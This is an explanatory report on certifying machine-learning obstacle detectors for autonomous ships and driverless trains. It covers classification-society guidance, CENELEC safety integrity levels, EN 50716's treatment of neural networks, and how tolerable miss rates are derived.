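The notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) belongs to a ship whose navigation system advises the crew on parts of the voyage and steers under supervision on others, with control shared between ship and shore. The container ship would need supervised autonomy for navigation, with control off the ship. A port or a charterer can learn from the notation who is in charge and from where, but not whether the lookout is a neural network or how well it performs.

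AROS is a voluntary notation, but a ship that carries it must meet its requirements. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) places these in Part 6, Chapter 12 of DNV's ship rules, which gives them a firmer status than CG-0264. In DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the engineer Mariah Kurtinaitis Joukes describes two parts: a risk-based process taken from CG-0264 and a set of functional requirements, including the ability to respond to abnormal events.

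DNV has a family of recommended practices for the learned component itself. The broadest is RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), which sets out how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. DNV scientist Hafver (2025) explains in the presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that the requirements in RP-0671 concern the assurance process, and that following this process produces the requirements for the AI component.

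The evidence is a structured argument. A claim such as "the system is safe" rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on facts, assumptions and a stated rationale. Each company involved produces an assurance module for its own part, and what Hafver calls assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. For example, the camera maker might guarantee a certain sharpness in rain, which the detector's developer could then rely on. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of RP-0671 in the magazine Operations Engineer, adds that the document gives guidance on probabilistic models, which engineers can use to calculate how uncertainty about one component affects a claim about the whole system.

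RP-0665 applies to machine learning applications and is closer in subject to NI692. DNV's *AI training course*, which teaches RP-0665, covers requirements for data, risk and quality management and for features such as performance, robustness, transparency and human oversight. Participants learn to determine the complexity level of a high-risk application and which requirements apply to it. DNV also has recommended practices for data-driven algorithms and models (RP-0510) and for data quality management (RP-0497, dated October 2023 in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue).

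These are all recommendations, and DNV (2023) addressed them to industry in general, from energy to healthcare. A shipowner has to follow them only if a contract or an approval basis requires it. DNV also wants assurance to continue after approval because models and their surroundings change. It repeated this position in March 2026.

Other societies, including ABS, ClassNK, the Korean Register and the China Classification Society, assess autonomous ships under their own documents. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers a different use of machine learning, non-destructive examination, such as searching for hidden cracks in a weld. It leaves responsibility for the result with people. An inspector can re-examine a doubtful weld, which is seldom possible with a boat the ship has already hit. IACS, the societies' international association, could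 in principle set common requirements. But DNV, writing before IMO adopted the MASS Code, noted that IACS did not fully regulate autonomous shipping and left the decision to flag states.

### One camera lookout under two sets of guidance

Suppose the supplier of the container ship's lookout system tests the detector and finds that it spots 97% of yachts in daylight but only 80% of small open boats at dusk. The supplier suspects that the training images contain too few such boats.

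Under NI692, the supplier would record this shortage in the dataset description, list it in the bias assessment and propose a remedy. More dusk images might help. Otherwise the supplier could exclude dusk from the design domain, and the deployer would need an automatic safeguard that acts when the light fades. The supplier proposes an acceptable score for small boats, and Bureau Veritas has to decide whether 80% is enough for a lookout, even though it has no method for crediting the ship's other sensors.

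Under DNV's approach, the main claim would concern the ship, perhaps that it detects small boats early enough to avoid them. The cameras, radar and remote operator would together support that claim. If the cameras found 80% of the boats and the radar found 90% of those they missed, the two together would find 98%, and the weak camera detector might be acceptable. But small wooden boats in choppy water are difficult for radar as well. If it found only half of the missed boats, the total would drop to 90%. The supplier would therefore need to test both sensors on the same boats at the same time, and a file on the detector alone would not contain those results.

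The system-level argument can also reveal problems with a detector that has excellent scores. If the supplier tested it with cameras 25 metres above the water and the shipyard mounts them at 15, one of the assumptions behind the scores no longer holds. An assurance contract between the two companies should expose the mismatch if it specifies camera height.

Suppliers will probably find NI692 easier to use because they know from the start which documents they need and can reuse most of them for several ships. RP-0671 requires more judgement, and a poor argument could look convincing because it is well organised. For a lookout, though, what matters is whether the ship detects a boat, and only an argument about the whole ship can show that. The two approaches are compatible, and the data records from NI692 would make good evidence in an RP-0671 argument.

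### A German proposal for testing from the outside

Both societies expect an assessor to read a great deal about how the developer built the system. *VerifAI* (Koch, Stach and colleagues, 2024) proposes an audit that relies much more on testing. The team worked at Fraunhofer CML, a German research centre for maritime logistics, with the Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH), which would carry out the audits.

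Koch and colleagues started from the European Union's Marine Equipment Directive, which governs the approval of equipment such as navigation instruments. Under the directive, either the design is examined (module B) and production is then checked (modules D, E and F), or units are examined individually (module G). They concluded that none of these modules suits AI systems. This is plausible, since much of the procedure checks that later units match the first. Software can be copied exactly, so the main difficulty is finding out whether the original works. They proposed an additional module K for this purpose.

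In the audit, BSH would treat the network as a black box, feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. Koch and colleagues leave out methods for explaining the network's decisions because, they argue, a manufacturer needs to know how the network reaches its results but a regulator only needs to know whether they are right. Manufacturers would not have to reveal their designs, and the same procedure works for any kind of model, as long as the manufacturer has frozen it so that it no longer learns.

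For a preliminary audit, the manufacturer submits the product divided into modules. BSH checks that the product is an AI system and that each module can be tested separately. It then examines each module's design domain and reviews the metrics and success criteria. The worked example is a camera device that measures the bearing of other ships. One module finds ships in images of 2,592 by 1,944 pixels, 15 times a second. The other converts their positions in the image into bearings, which BSH can check against AIS or radar.

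For the first module, Koch and colleagues suggest counting hits and misses. In their illustration, the detector identifies 980 ships, misses 4, raises 1 false alarm and correctly reports no ship 265 times. An assessor can learn far more about a lookout from the resulting recall of 99.6% than from the accuracy figure in Bureau Veritas' sample. But the 1,250 results would amount to only 83 seconds of video at the device's frame rate, so an auditor would have to choose images from many different encounters to learn much.

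Koch and colleagues say a module should produce no output in conditions outside its design domain, to avoid unexpected decisions. This is a weakness in the proposal, because an empty output from a ship detector normally means that no ships are present. The module would need a separate signal to report that it is not working, and the rest of the ship would have to respond to that signal.

The manufacturer also sets the success criteria, although they should be at least as strict as any existing standard for similar components. If the manufacturer doesn't state how accurate the bearings are, the study recommends assuming "a sensible value". BSH could therefore verify independently that a detector performs as the manufacturer claims, but it would still have to decide whether that performance is good enough for a ship.

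### The case for and against pass marks

Without pass marks, acceptance depends on the surveyor. One surveyor might accept 95% recall for small boats while another might require 99%, and both could defend their decision under the same guidance. The supplier cannot know in advance which threshold it must meet. Societies also compete for customers, so a strict one risks losing work to a more lenient one.

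DNV staff concede part of this objection. Vogler, Sames and colleagues write that early projects qualified each case separately, which led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety required and to considerable extra engineering. They expect AROS to help because suppliers can reuse systems that have already qualified, but they still see a need for more detailed, quantitative performance measures and for standardised tests.

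The usual argument against fixed standards is that they would be premature. Are Jørgensen, a DNV engineer quoted in *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, argues that specific requirements cannot fully cover the many new concepts in autonomous ships, and calls the risk-based approach "deliberately broad". Some developers do not know what they will build until they have "tried and failed a bit", and a flexible process lets them experiment safely.

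This is a good argument against setting a pass mark today, but a weaker one against common tests. There are no agreed test scenes yet, and a developer who selects the images can reach almost any score. Societies could already require that recall be measured for each type of vessel, distance and light level on a shared set of images that developers never see, as in the railway benchmark by Bätz and colleagues. They could publish the results for a few years and then set the pass marks. Koch and colleagues similarly recommend that audit authorities and test institutions agree on international standards for metrics and success criteria, and build a shared database of design domains that have passed an audit.

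Even a well-chosen recall figure would not establish how often a ship may fail to notice another vessel. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) draws on functional safety to address machine learning in safety-critical ship functions. In functional safety, engineers first decide how often a safety function may fail, then show that the design stays within that limit. European railways have long worked this way, setting failure rates and development methods for each safety level.

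## Rail safety integrity levels and why a neural network does not fit them

European rail engineers start from the accident they want to prevent and work down to the software that helps prevent it. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, describes the steps in three standards: EN 50126 for safety management across the railway, EN 50129 for electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716 for software used in signalling and in equipment on trains. EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023) replaced EN 50128, which national standards bodies had to withdraw by 30 October 2026.

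A learned obstacle detector can go through the early steps like any other component, but its developers then have trouble showing that they built it by the prescribed methods.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Suppose a railway wants to run a regional train without a driver. The railway and its supplier define the system and list its hazards, including failure to brake for an obstacle on the track.

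Analysts then set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of that failure. EN 50129, whose Dutch edition is NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), leaves the acceptable level of risk to national or international law. Analysts can estimate the risk explicitly, compare the new system with an existing one, or use a qualitative method. Suppose, for example, that they arrive at one dangerous failure in five million operating hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

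Engineers then divide this rate among the functions whose failure would cause the hazard. If only a detector failure can cause it, the detector gets the whole rate. If a failure of either the detector or the brake command can cause it, the two share the rate. The engineers look up each function's share in the following table to find its safety integrity level (SIL).

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
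|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years of continuous operation |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

The illustrative rate falls within SIL 2. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report estimates for automated driving functions that range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. A safety-related function that is allowed to fail more often than once in 100,000 hours needs only Basic Integrity, a level below SIL 1 with lighter requirements.

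For functions that act only occasionally, many safety standards also set an acceptable chance of failure per use. EN 50129 does not, partly to avoid ambiguity and partly because engineers can convert that limit to an hourly rate. For an obstacle detector, the conversion depends on how often there is something on the track, because the detector can miss an obstacle only when one is present.

The driver's task of watching the track never had a safety integrity level (SIL), because CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* does not allow engineers to assign one to a function that is not electronic. When a detector replaces the driver, the task gets a SIL for the first time, so engineers have no earlier level to reuse.

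Software has the same level as the function it serves, and EN 50716 lists suitable development methods for each level. From SIL 1 upwards, an independent assessor judges whether the developers applied these methods properly and whether the software is fit for purpose. The assessor may work for the supplier, but in a separate part of the organisation from the project team.

EU authorisation covers a complete vehicle or a complete fixed installation, not a detector on its own, as Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain from the viewpoint of the French rail safety authority in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. They imagine a detector that labels what is ahead as a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or nothing. The train brakes for the first four but accelerates through smoke to get clear of a fire. Mistaking a person for a tree would then do no harm,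 because the train would still brake, but mistaking a person for smoke would make it speed up. An assessor therefore needs to know how the train responds to each label to judge how serious an error is.

### Why software earns its level through process

Hardware wears out, and engineers can measure how often it fails. Suppose a safety function runs on two identical circuit boards, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours, and the system needs an hour to discover a failed board and bring the train to a safe state. The function fails dangerously only if the second board fails within that hour. The formula in EN 50129 gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 1, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which meets SIL 3.

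Now suppose that both boards run the same program, which contains the wrong braking distance for a steep slope. The boards agree, but both are wrong. The fault has been there since the programmer typed it, and it takes effect whenever a train reaches such a slope. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Because programs do not wear out, watching a thousand copies for signs of wear would not reveal the fault.

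CENELEC considers it infeasible to put a rate on systematic failures and concedes that there is "no known way to prove the absence of faults" in reasonably complex software. Its standards therefore prescribe methods that make such faults less likely and easier to find. Developers who have followed the methods for a level may leave systematic failures out of the calculation showing that the function meets its failure rate. Software described as SIL 4 has been developed using the methods for that level, but nobody has confirmed by measurement that it fails only once in 100 million hours.

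EN 50716 rates dozens of methods for each level. The table shows a few of them.

| Method | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the program into modules | Highly recommended | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Tracing requirements through design, code and tests | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Tests that execute every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
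| Tests that execute every branch | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Developers who omit a highly recommended method, or use one that is not recommended, must justify this in writing. CENELEC has also approved certain combinations of methods. If developers choose one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that they applied it correctly. None of the approved combinations for software architecture includes machine learning.

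Methods and failure rates are less closely linked than the SIL table suggests. SIL 1 and SIL 2 share the same software methods, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the failure rates within each pair differ by a factor of ten. When the standards were new, the belief that SIL 4 methods would produce SIL 4 failure rates rested on expert opinion.

In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, the retired engineer Roger Short tried to check this opinion against experience. He collected published figures for train-control units on board trains and for four types of electronic interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. These systems had run for about 710 million hours in total without causing an accident. Short cautiously assumed one accident anyway, which gave a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

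But a SIL limits dangerous failures, and most of these do not end in an accident. In Britain, trains had passed about 500 signals at danger for every resulting accident. Short applied a similar ratio to equipment and arrived at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which would be only SIL 2. Adding rough estimates for equipment without published figures lowered the rate to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. These are cautious upper estimates because the data are sparse and the accident was invented, so they neither show that the equipment is worse than it should be nor confirm the SIL 4 rate.

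Nobody has proved that the established methods deliver the promised rates, so a developer of neural networks would have some grounds to complain of a double standard. But conventional rail software has a largely reassuring record over decades of service, and the methods that produced it don't work on a neural network.

### A small obstacle detector

Boucault and colleagues identify three ways in which a correctly programmed network can still give a wrong answer. The chosen type of model may be unable to distinguish cases that it should. The training images may leave out situations that occur in service. Training may also stop at weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that are not the best available.

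A toy detector, for example, receives a greyscale picture of the track, 100 by 100 pixels. It has 50 units. Each unit multiplies the 10,000 brightness values by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final step weights and adds the 50 outputs, and the train brakes if the total exceeds a threshold. The program is a few dozen lines long but has 500,101 adjustable numbers, and real detectors have millions.

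Thomas and Conrad examine the problems with traceability, test coverage and verification that a neural network causes under EN 50716. They take these problems from work that Dmitriev and colleagues published in 2021.

### Tracing a requirement to half a million numbers

In a door control program, an engineer can trace the safety requirement to the lines of code that block the motors while a door is open. The engineer can also trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and a line that serves none is suspicious.

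The toy detector might be required to find an adult on the track at up to 100 metres in daylight. Training sets all the weights together, and all of them contribute to every answer, so nobody can trace this requirement to particular weights. If weight number 214,307 is −0.0183, nobody can name the requirement behind it or say whether −0.0184 would be a mistake. Traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the detector cannot meet the standard at those levels, however well it performs.

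The proposed remedy, which Thomas and Conrad credit to Schleiss and colleagues, is to split the operational design domain into many very small ones. One of these micro domains might cover an adult standing between the rails, 50 to 75 metres away, on straight track in dry weather at dusk. Each has its own requirement, training images and tests. The engineer can then trace the general requirement to a specific one and then to the relevant images, but not yet into the network.

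For the last step, Thomas and Conrad suggest using explanation methods to identify which parts of the network help to meet each requirement. They acknowledge that this would be a partial solution at best. In the toy detector, perhaps 12 of the 50 units respond strongly to adults at dusk. The same 12 units would probably also respond to signal posts and to adults at noon, so an engineer could not change one of them to meet one requirement without affecting others.

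The number of domains is a practical difficulty. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four track layouts, six distance bands, five kinds of obstacle and four positions already make 9,600 combinations. The RailGoerl24 dataset of Tagiew and colleagues has 12,205 images, an average of about 1.3 per combination. Developers can merge or exclude combinations, but they have to justify treating merged ones as equivalent.

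### Full test coverage from two pictures

Rail software developers measure test coverage in two ways. Requirements coverage shows whether there are tests for everything the software is supposed to do. Structural coverage shows how much of the program those tests execute, and is mainly used to find functions that are not in the requirements. For example, the door control software might contain a leftover maintenance shortcut that releases the motors when someone enters a code. No test based on the requirements would execute those lines, so the coverage report would show them as unexecuted.

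Almost any picture makes the toy detector execute nearly all of its code. Some of the 50 sums will be positive and others negative, so one picture takes both branches of that decision. Only the final comparison needs two pictures, one that makes the train brake and one that does not. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, developers may measure branch coverage together with coverage of compound conditions (decisions that combine several tests). The toy program has no compound conditions, so two pictures are enough for full coverage.

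The network can still behave in unintended ways. If most people in the training pictures wore reflective vests, it may respond to a bright patch at chest height and miss a person in a dark coat. This is the equivalent of the programmer's shortcut, but it leaves no unexecuted lines of code because it is spread across weights that the program uses for every picture.

CENELEC also accepts path coverage, the strictest measure, which counts every possible sequence of branches through the program. In the toy detector, each of the 50 units can be on or off, which makes up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a million pictures a second would take almost 36 years, assuming someone could find a suitable picture for each. Two pictures are therefore too few for a meaningful test, and full path coverage is impractical even for a detector this small.

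Micro domains help with requirements coverage, because a developer can show that each of the 9,600 requirements has tests. They do not solve the problem of structural coverage, which Thomas and Conrad find has no universally accepted measure for a neural network. Counting the units activated during the tests is an inadequate substitute, because a handful of pictures could activate all 50 units in the toy detector without including anyone in a dark coat.

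EN 50716 allows other coverage criteria if the developer can justify them. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose one based on the network's internal structure. They analyse its layers mathematically to divide all possible images into classes, then use statistical tests over these classes to estimate the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that showing the tests have exercised the whole trained network requires knowledge of its internal structure. This is closer to the purpose of structural coverage than counting lines or active units, but an assessor would be accepting a research method in place of an established one.

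### What a reviewer can read

The third difficulty is verification. In conventional projects, people do much of the checking by reading requirements and code. A reviewer can notice that a programmer wrote "greater than" instead of "less than", or that two requirements contradict each other. EN 50716 requires source code to be readable, understandable and testable. The toy detector's few dozen lines easily meet this requirement, but they contain almost nothing about obstacles, because the network stores what it has learned about them in its weights. Reading the weights at one per second would take nearly six days without a break, and it would not help a reviewer understand the network.

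Testing can replace part of the reviewer's work. Micro domains make the tests specific enough to be informative. A developer could report that the detector found adults in dark coats at dusk in 188 of 200 pictures, and a reviewer could judge whether that is acceptable and whether the pictures are varied enough. But the reviewer learns nothing about situations that nobody thought to include.

Thomas and Conrad estimate that all these measures, combined with careful control of the training data, might bring a learned component to Basic Integrity or perhaps to an initial safety integrity level. That is too low for most safety-critical functions, so they expect the rest of the system to provide the remaining integrity.

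### A failure rate without the process

In one respect, a neural network is easier to assess than conventional software, because its errors are frequent enough to count. A developer can show it 10,000 new pictures of people on the track and report how many people it misses. Strictly speaking, these misses are systematic failures, because a frozen network always gives the same answer for the same picture. But the pictures vary so much that the misses look random to an observer. Short makes a similar point about all equipment, arguing that whether a failure is systematic or random depends on whether the observer knows its cause.

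EN 50129 does not accept a measured rate in place of a prescribed process, although doing so would seem reasonable because the process was only ever a substitute for a measurement. To achieve a SIL, the developer must meet the conditions for quality management, safety management and technical safety as well as the corresponding numerical target. A neural network with a measured rate may still fail these conditions, which conventional software can meet without one.

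This strictness is justified because a measured miss rate is valid only for images like those in the test, and a railway will eventually produce different ones. Boucault and colleagues still expect any safety demonstration for a learned component to be partly statistical, because they see little prospect of a formal proof that it is accurate.

### What EN 50716 contains on AI

Developers may still use a technique that EN 50716 rates "not recommended" if they record their reasons. CENELEC also gives this rating to backward recovery, which returns a faulty program to an earlier state. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, traceability is highly recommended but not mandatory, so a team could in principle justify both using a learned detector and not meeting the traceability recommendation, and try to convince the assessor. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, traceability is mandatory, which is a bigger obstacle than the rating.

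An informative annex explains CENELEC's caution. It separates the parts of a machine learning project that resemble ordinary programming from those that do not. Developers can write the network's program, the training algorithm and the software of the computer it runs on according to the standard, and should do so if the application needs a SIL. What training adds is the problem. CENELEC lists four challenges and is not confident that existing techniques, or those now in development, can solve them:

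- The training data must be accurate and so complete that a situation missing from it is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice.
- Nobody can see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so test coverage remains unknown and static analysis cannot supplement the tests.
- A network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, but this makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right function.
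- Small changes to a picture can completely change the answer, because the network relies on statistical correlations instead of causes.

The annex concludes that no generally recognised good practice has emerged yet, and it does not specify what evidence would be enough for an assessor. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) points out that EN 50126 gives no guidance on this either.

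CENELEC is now amending EN 50716, but the amendment would not admit a learned detector. The draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), was open for comments until 26 June 2026. It introduces no new technical requirements and adds guidance mainly on using AI tools, including generative AI, in software development. According to CENELEC (2026), the working group planned to clarify that the table with the "not recommended" rating mainly concerns safety-related functions and to give examples of AI in areas not critical to safety. CENELEC lists April 2027 as the publication date.

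### Standards from other industries

European law lets an applicant show that a railway change is safe by methods other than those in EN 50716. Under Regulation 402/2013, which governs risk assessment, the applicant can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted code for safety-critical machine learning, and consider driverless metros too well protected to serve as a comparison. That leaves explicit estimation, for which engineers can borrow methods from elsewhere.

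Deutsche Bahn reached the same conclusion for a robot that photographs the undersides of trains so that software can search for damage. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) reports that the company applied EN 50716 to the conventional software, even though the robot is neither signalling nor part of a train. For the learned model, Deutsche Bahn and a research institute reviewed automotive, medical, aviation and rail rulebooks, and found that those already published covered individual topics but not the whole task. The company then wrote its own requirements for matters such as data, labelling, testing and monitoring.

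The most directly relevant document is the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which supplements the existing standards for vehicle electronics. It addresses AI components that give wrong outputs although nothing in them is broken, a problem for which EN 50716 has no method. Developers following it choose an AI approach, specify and collect data, analyse safety, and carry out verification and validation. Each phase produces evidence for a structured safety argument.

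For the toy detector, this would mean specifying in advance that the pictures must include people in dark coats, analysing what happens if the network misses them, and testing whether it does. But Zeller and Schnitzer note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements that the AI must fulfil. The guidance from ship classification societies does not specify them either. A rail applicant is somewhat better off, since the tolerable hazard rate at least provides a number from which to derive these requirements.

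ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI that is not tied to any industry, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. An obstacle detector would have to qualify for the second class, and its developer would have to show that the additional methods are good enough. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to set requirements, which a technical report cannot do.

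Aviation engineers have been preparing ED-324, a process standard for AI, which had already missed its planned publication date of late 2024 when Thomas and Conrad wrote. Thomas and Conrad also mention a less prescriptive approach from aviation, in which the developers argue that they have understood what the system should do (intent), that it does this (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). Innocuity comes closest to what structural coverage is supposed to establish, but the developers still need evidence for it.

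Borrowing standards from outside rail is easiest when it is limited to the learned component. Peleska and colleagues would certify most of a driverless freight train under the established rail standards and use newer ones, including UL 4600 for autonomous products, only for obstacle detection. An assessor would then have far less unfamiliar evidence to judge. Zeller and Schnitzer caution that rail and road certification requirements differ, so a safety argument accepted for a car will still need reworking for a train.

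### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy directly to some of these products, such as machinery and lifts, but not to most transport products, including railway vehicles and marine equipment.

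Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the Rail Interoperability Directive and the Marine Equipment Directive. A train's obstacle detector would therefore still go through railway authorisation, and a ship's lookout system would go through marine approval if the Marine Equipment Directive covers that type of equipment. The Act affects either system only after the Commission changes that sector's rules. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so applicants need to check these provisions in the amended text.

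AI that railways use outside the train may fall under different provisions. When Walter and Hegemann wrote about Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot, there was no final agreement on whether it was a high-risk system under the Act. The company had already included the requirements for high-risk systems in its own safety requirements, so the classification would have changed little. Walter and Hegemann found that the Act had too little technical detail to help them show that the robot was safe.

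## How reliable obstacle detection has to be

Whichever standard a rail developer borrows for a learned detector, someone has to decide how often the detector may miss an obstacle. One target that researchers have proposed for driverless trains allows one dangerous failure every ten million hours, another is a range of safety integrity levels, and a third allows one miss per hundred obstacles. These targets look very different partly because they use different units and partly because they don't count the same obstacles.

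### Three ways to accept a risk

European law offers three routes: a code of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit risk estimate. The code of practice takes the least work because a hazard covered by a suitable code needs no further analysis. The code must be relevant to the hazard, available to the assessor, and generally recognised in the rail sector.

The German project ATO-RISK looked for ways to accept the risks of driverless main-line trains and found existing codes of practice that could be used. Braband, Kinas and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation*, give the example of fire protection, where the standard already has a category for automated trains without trained staff. For people on the track at a platform, they would reuse the guideline used for the Nuremberg metro, which requires a system to detect a ball 30 centimetres across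 and whose requirements amount to SIL 1. This guideline suits only trains that enter the station slowly, not trains that pass through at speed.

No code covers obstacle detection on the open line. According to a report on safe.trAIn, the German regional train project, there were also no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception.

ATO-RISK excludes trespassers and suicides when setting the target for a detector, although the detector should still find them as well as it can. German law forbids people to enter the railway without permission, and the project treats that law as the code of practice that makes the risk acceptable. The target does cover children, disabled people, track workers and anyone who has slipped down an embankment. Because a camera can't distinguish an adult who is trespassing from one who is confused, the exclusion mainly affects the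 target and has less effect on what the detector has to do.

A comparison needs a reference system with a proven safety record, similar functions and interfaces, and similar operating and environmental conditions. Driverless metros do not qualify because their tracks are closed. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the human driver does, since the regulation requires similar functions, not identical ones. They report that experts agree a colour camera is similar enough to an eye. If a detector's sensors are not similar enough, the applicant has to use another reference system or another principle to show at least the same level of safety.

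The legal argument is reasonable, but nobody has established how well drivers detect obstacles, so applicants have to use an explicit estimate for the comparison.

### Where the targets come from

Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in ten million hours, for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, a figure they take from a 2018 analysis by Rangra and colleagues. The justification is that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would, so safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) is strict enough. That reasoning holds for a fallen tree that might derail the train, but not for a person on the track, who is in as much danger from a freight train as from a passenger train.

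ATO-RISK derived its targets function by function. Germany has too little accident data for a fully quantitative analysis, so the project used a matrix from a German pre-standard for railway signalling. For each way a function can fail, analysts choose the class of accident that would typically follow, assuming a severe but credible case instead of an average one. They then account for anything else that might prevent the accident and read the tolerable failure rate from the matrix. This method produced the range from SIL 1 to SIL 3 that Thomas and Conrad report.

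The project checked these results against estimates of human error and against accident statistics, looking only for order-of-magnitude agreement. Braband and colleagues would still accept a tenfold difference in models this complex. Each safety integrity level (SIL) spans a factor of ten, so a SIL 2 target from this method could perhaps as easily have been SIL 1 or SIL 3.

In Zeller's presentation safe.trAIn (2025), the aim is for the system to be "overall as good as driver". Because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, the project measures safety per obstacle instead of per hour. It allows a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1%, derived from ATO-RISK and further analysis.

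A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1% corresponds to a recall of 99% only if recall is measured per encounter with an obstacle. As a train approaches a fallen tree, the camera takes hundreds of pictures of the tree, and a detector that misses it in the first fifty may still find it in time. Requiring 99% recall per picture could be stricter or weaker than requiring it per encounter, depending on how the misses cluster.

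### From misses per obstacle to failures per hour

The hourly hazard rate is the number of dangerous obstacles per hour multiplied by the miss rate, the probability of missing one. The encounter rates in this table are illustrative.

| One dangerous obstacle every | Hazard rate if the detector misses 1% | Highest miss rate that meets 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1% |
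| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.01% |

The freight target and the safe.trAIn target are equivalent if a train meets one obstacle every 100,000 hours. If it meets one every 1,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles fails a hundred times as often as the freight target allows and only just reaches SIL 1.

Accident records give a rough idea of the real rate. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) uses the raw records of one European region from January 2022 to January 2024, which list 921 accidents on a network with about 700 train trips a day. At the study's assumed trip length of an hour and a half, that is about one accident per 870 hours of running.

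Many of these accidents, such as stones thrown at trains and branches in the overhead line, would not count as failures of obstacle detection. But the three most common types were collisions with wild animals, people and trees, and each happened to a given train about once every one to two years. At seven and a half hours of running a day, that is once every 2,700 to 5,500 running hours.

For people alone, a detector that missed 1% of them would fail about two to four times in a million hours, which is within SIL 1. To meet the freight target, it could miss no more than one person in about 1,800 to 3,700. These figures are based only on people hit by trains, so the true number of encounters is somewhat higher and the permitted miss rate somewhat lower.

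The records don't separate suicides and trespassers from people who were on the track by accident. If nine in ten of these people belonged to the groups that ATO-RISK leaves out, the encounter rate would fall to a tenth and the permitted miss rate would rise tenfold, for the same camera on the same line. An hourly target for a learned detector therefore means little without a list of the obstacles that count and an encounter rate for the route. Braband and colleagues suggest working out the figures for a defined area or use.

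The freight target and the 1% target cover only missed obstacles. Thomas and Conrad also include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals. Because obstacles are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can make a train brake more often for nothing than for a real obstacle. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36 million in 1,000 hours. If one picture in a million caused unjustified braking, the train would brake for nothing 36 times in those 1,000 hours, in which it would meet only one real obstacle at the highest encounter rate in the table.

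### Two estimates of driver performance

According to Thomas and Conrad, simple approaches assume that a driver makes one error in a thousand hours, which would lead to comparatively demanding targets for perception systems. But that rate is a hundred times the highest that SIL 1 allows, so it would not be a demanding target. The assumption makes sense only as one error per thousand obstacles, which is ten times stricter than the 1% in safe.trAIn.

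ATO-RISK's own estimates are error rates per action. For an obstacle that the driver can clearly recognise, a German method from 1993 gives one or two errors per thousand actions, depending on whether the project's correction is applied. A British method designed for railways gives about three to nine per thousand, which is fairly close. Both methods start from general categories of human tasks and adjust for conditions such as stress, shift work and lack of time. Their results differ by a factor of up to a hundred when the driver can't immediately tell whether an object is a relevant obstacle. In that case the British method gives error probabilities of up to one, meaning certain failure.

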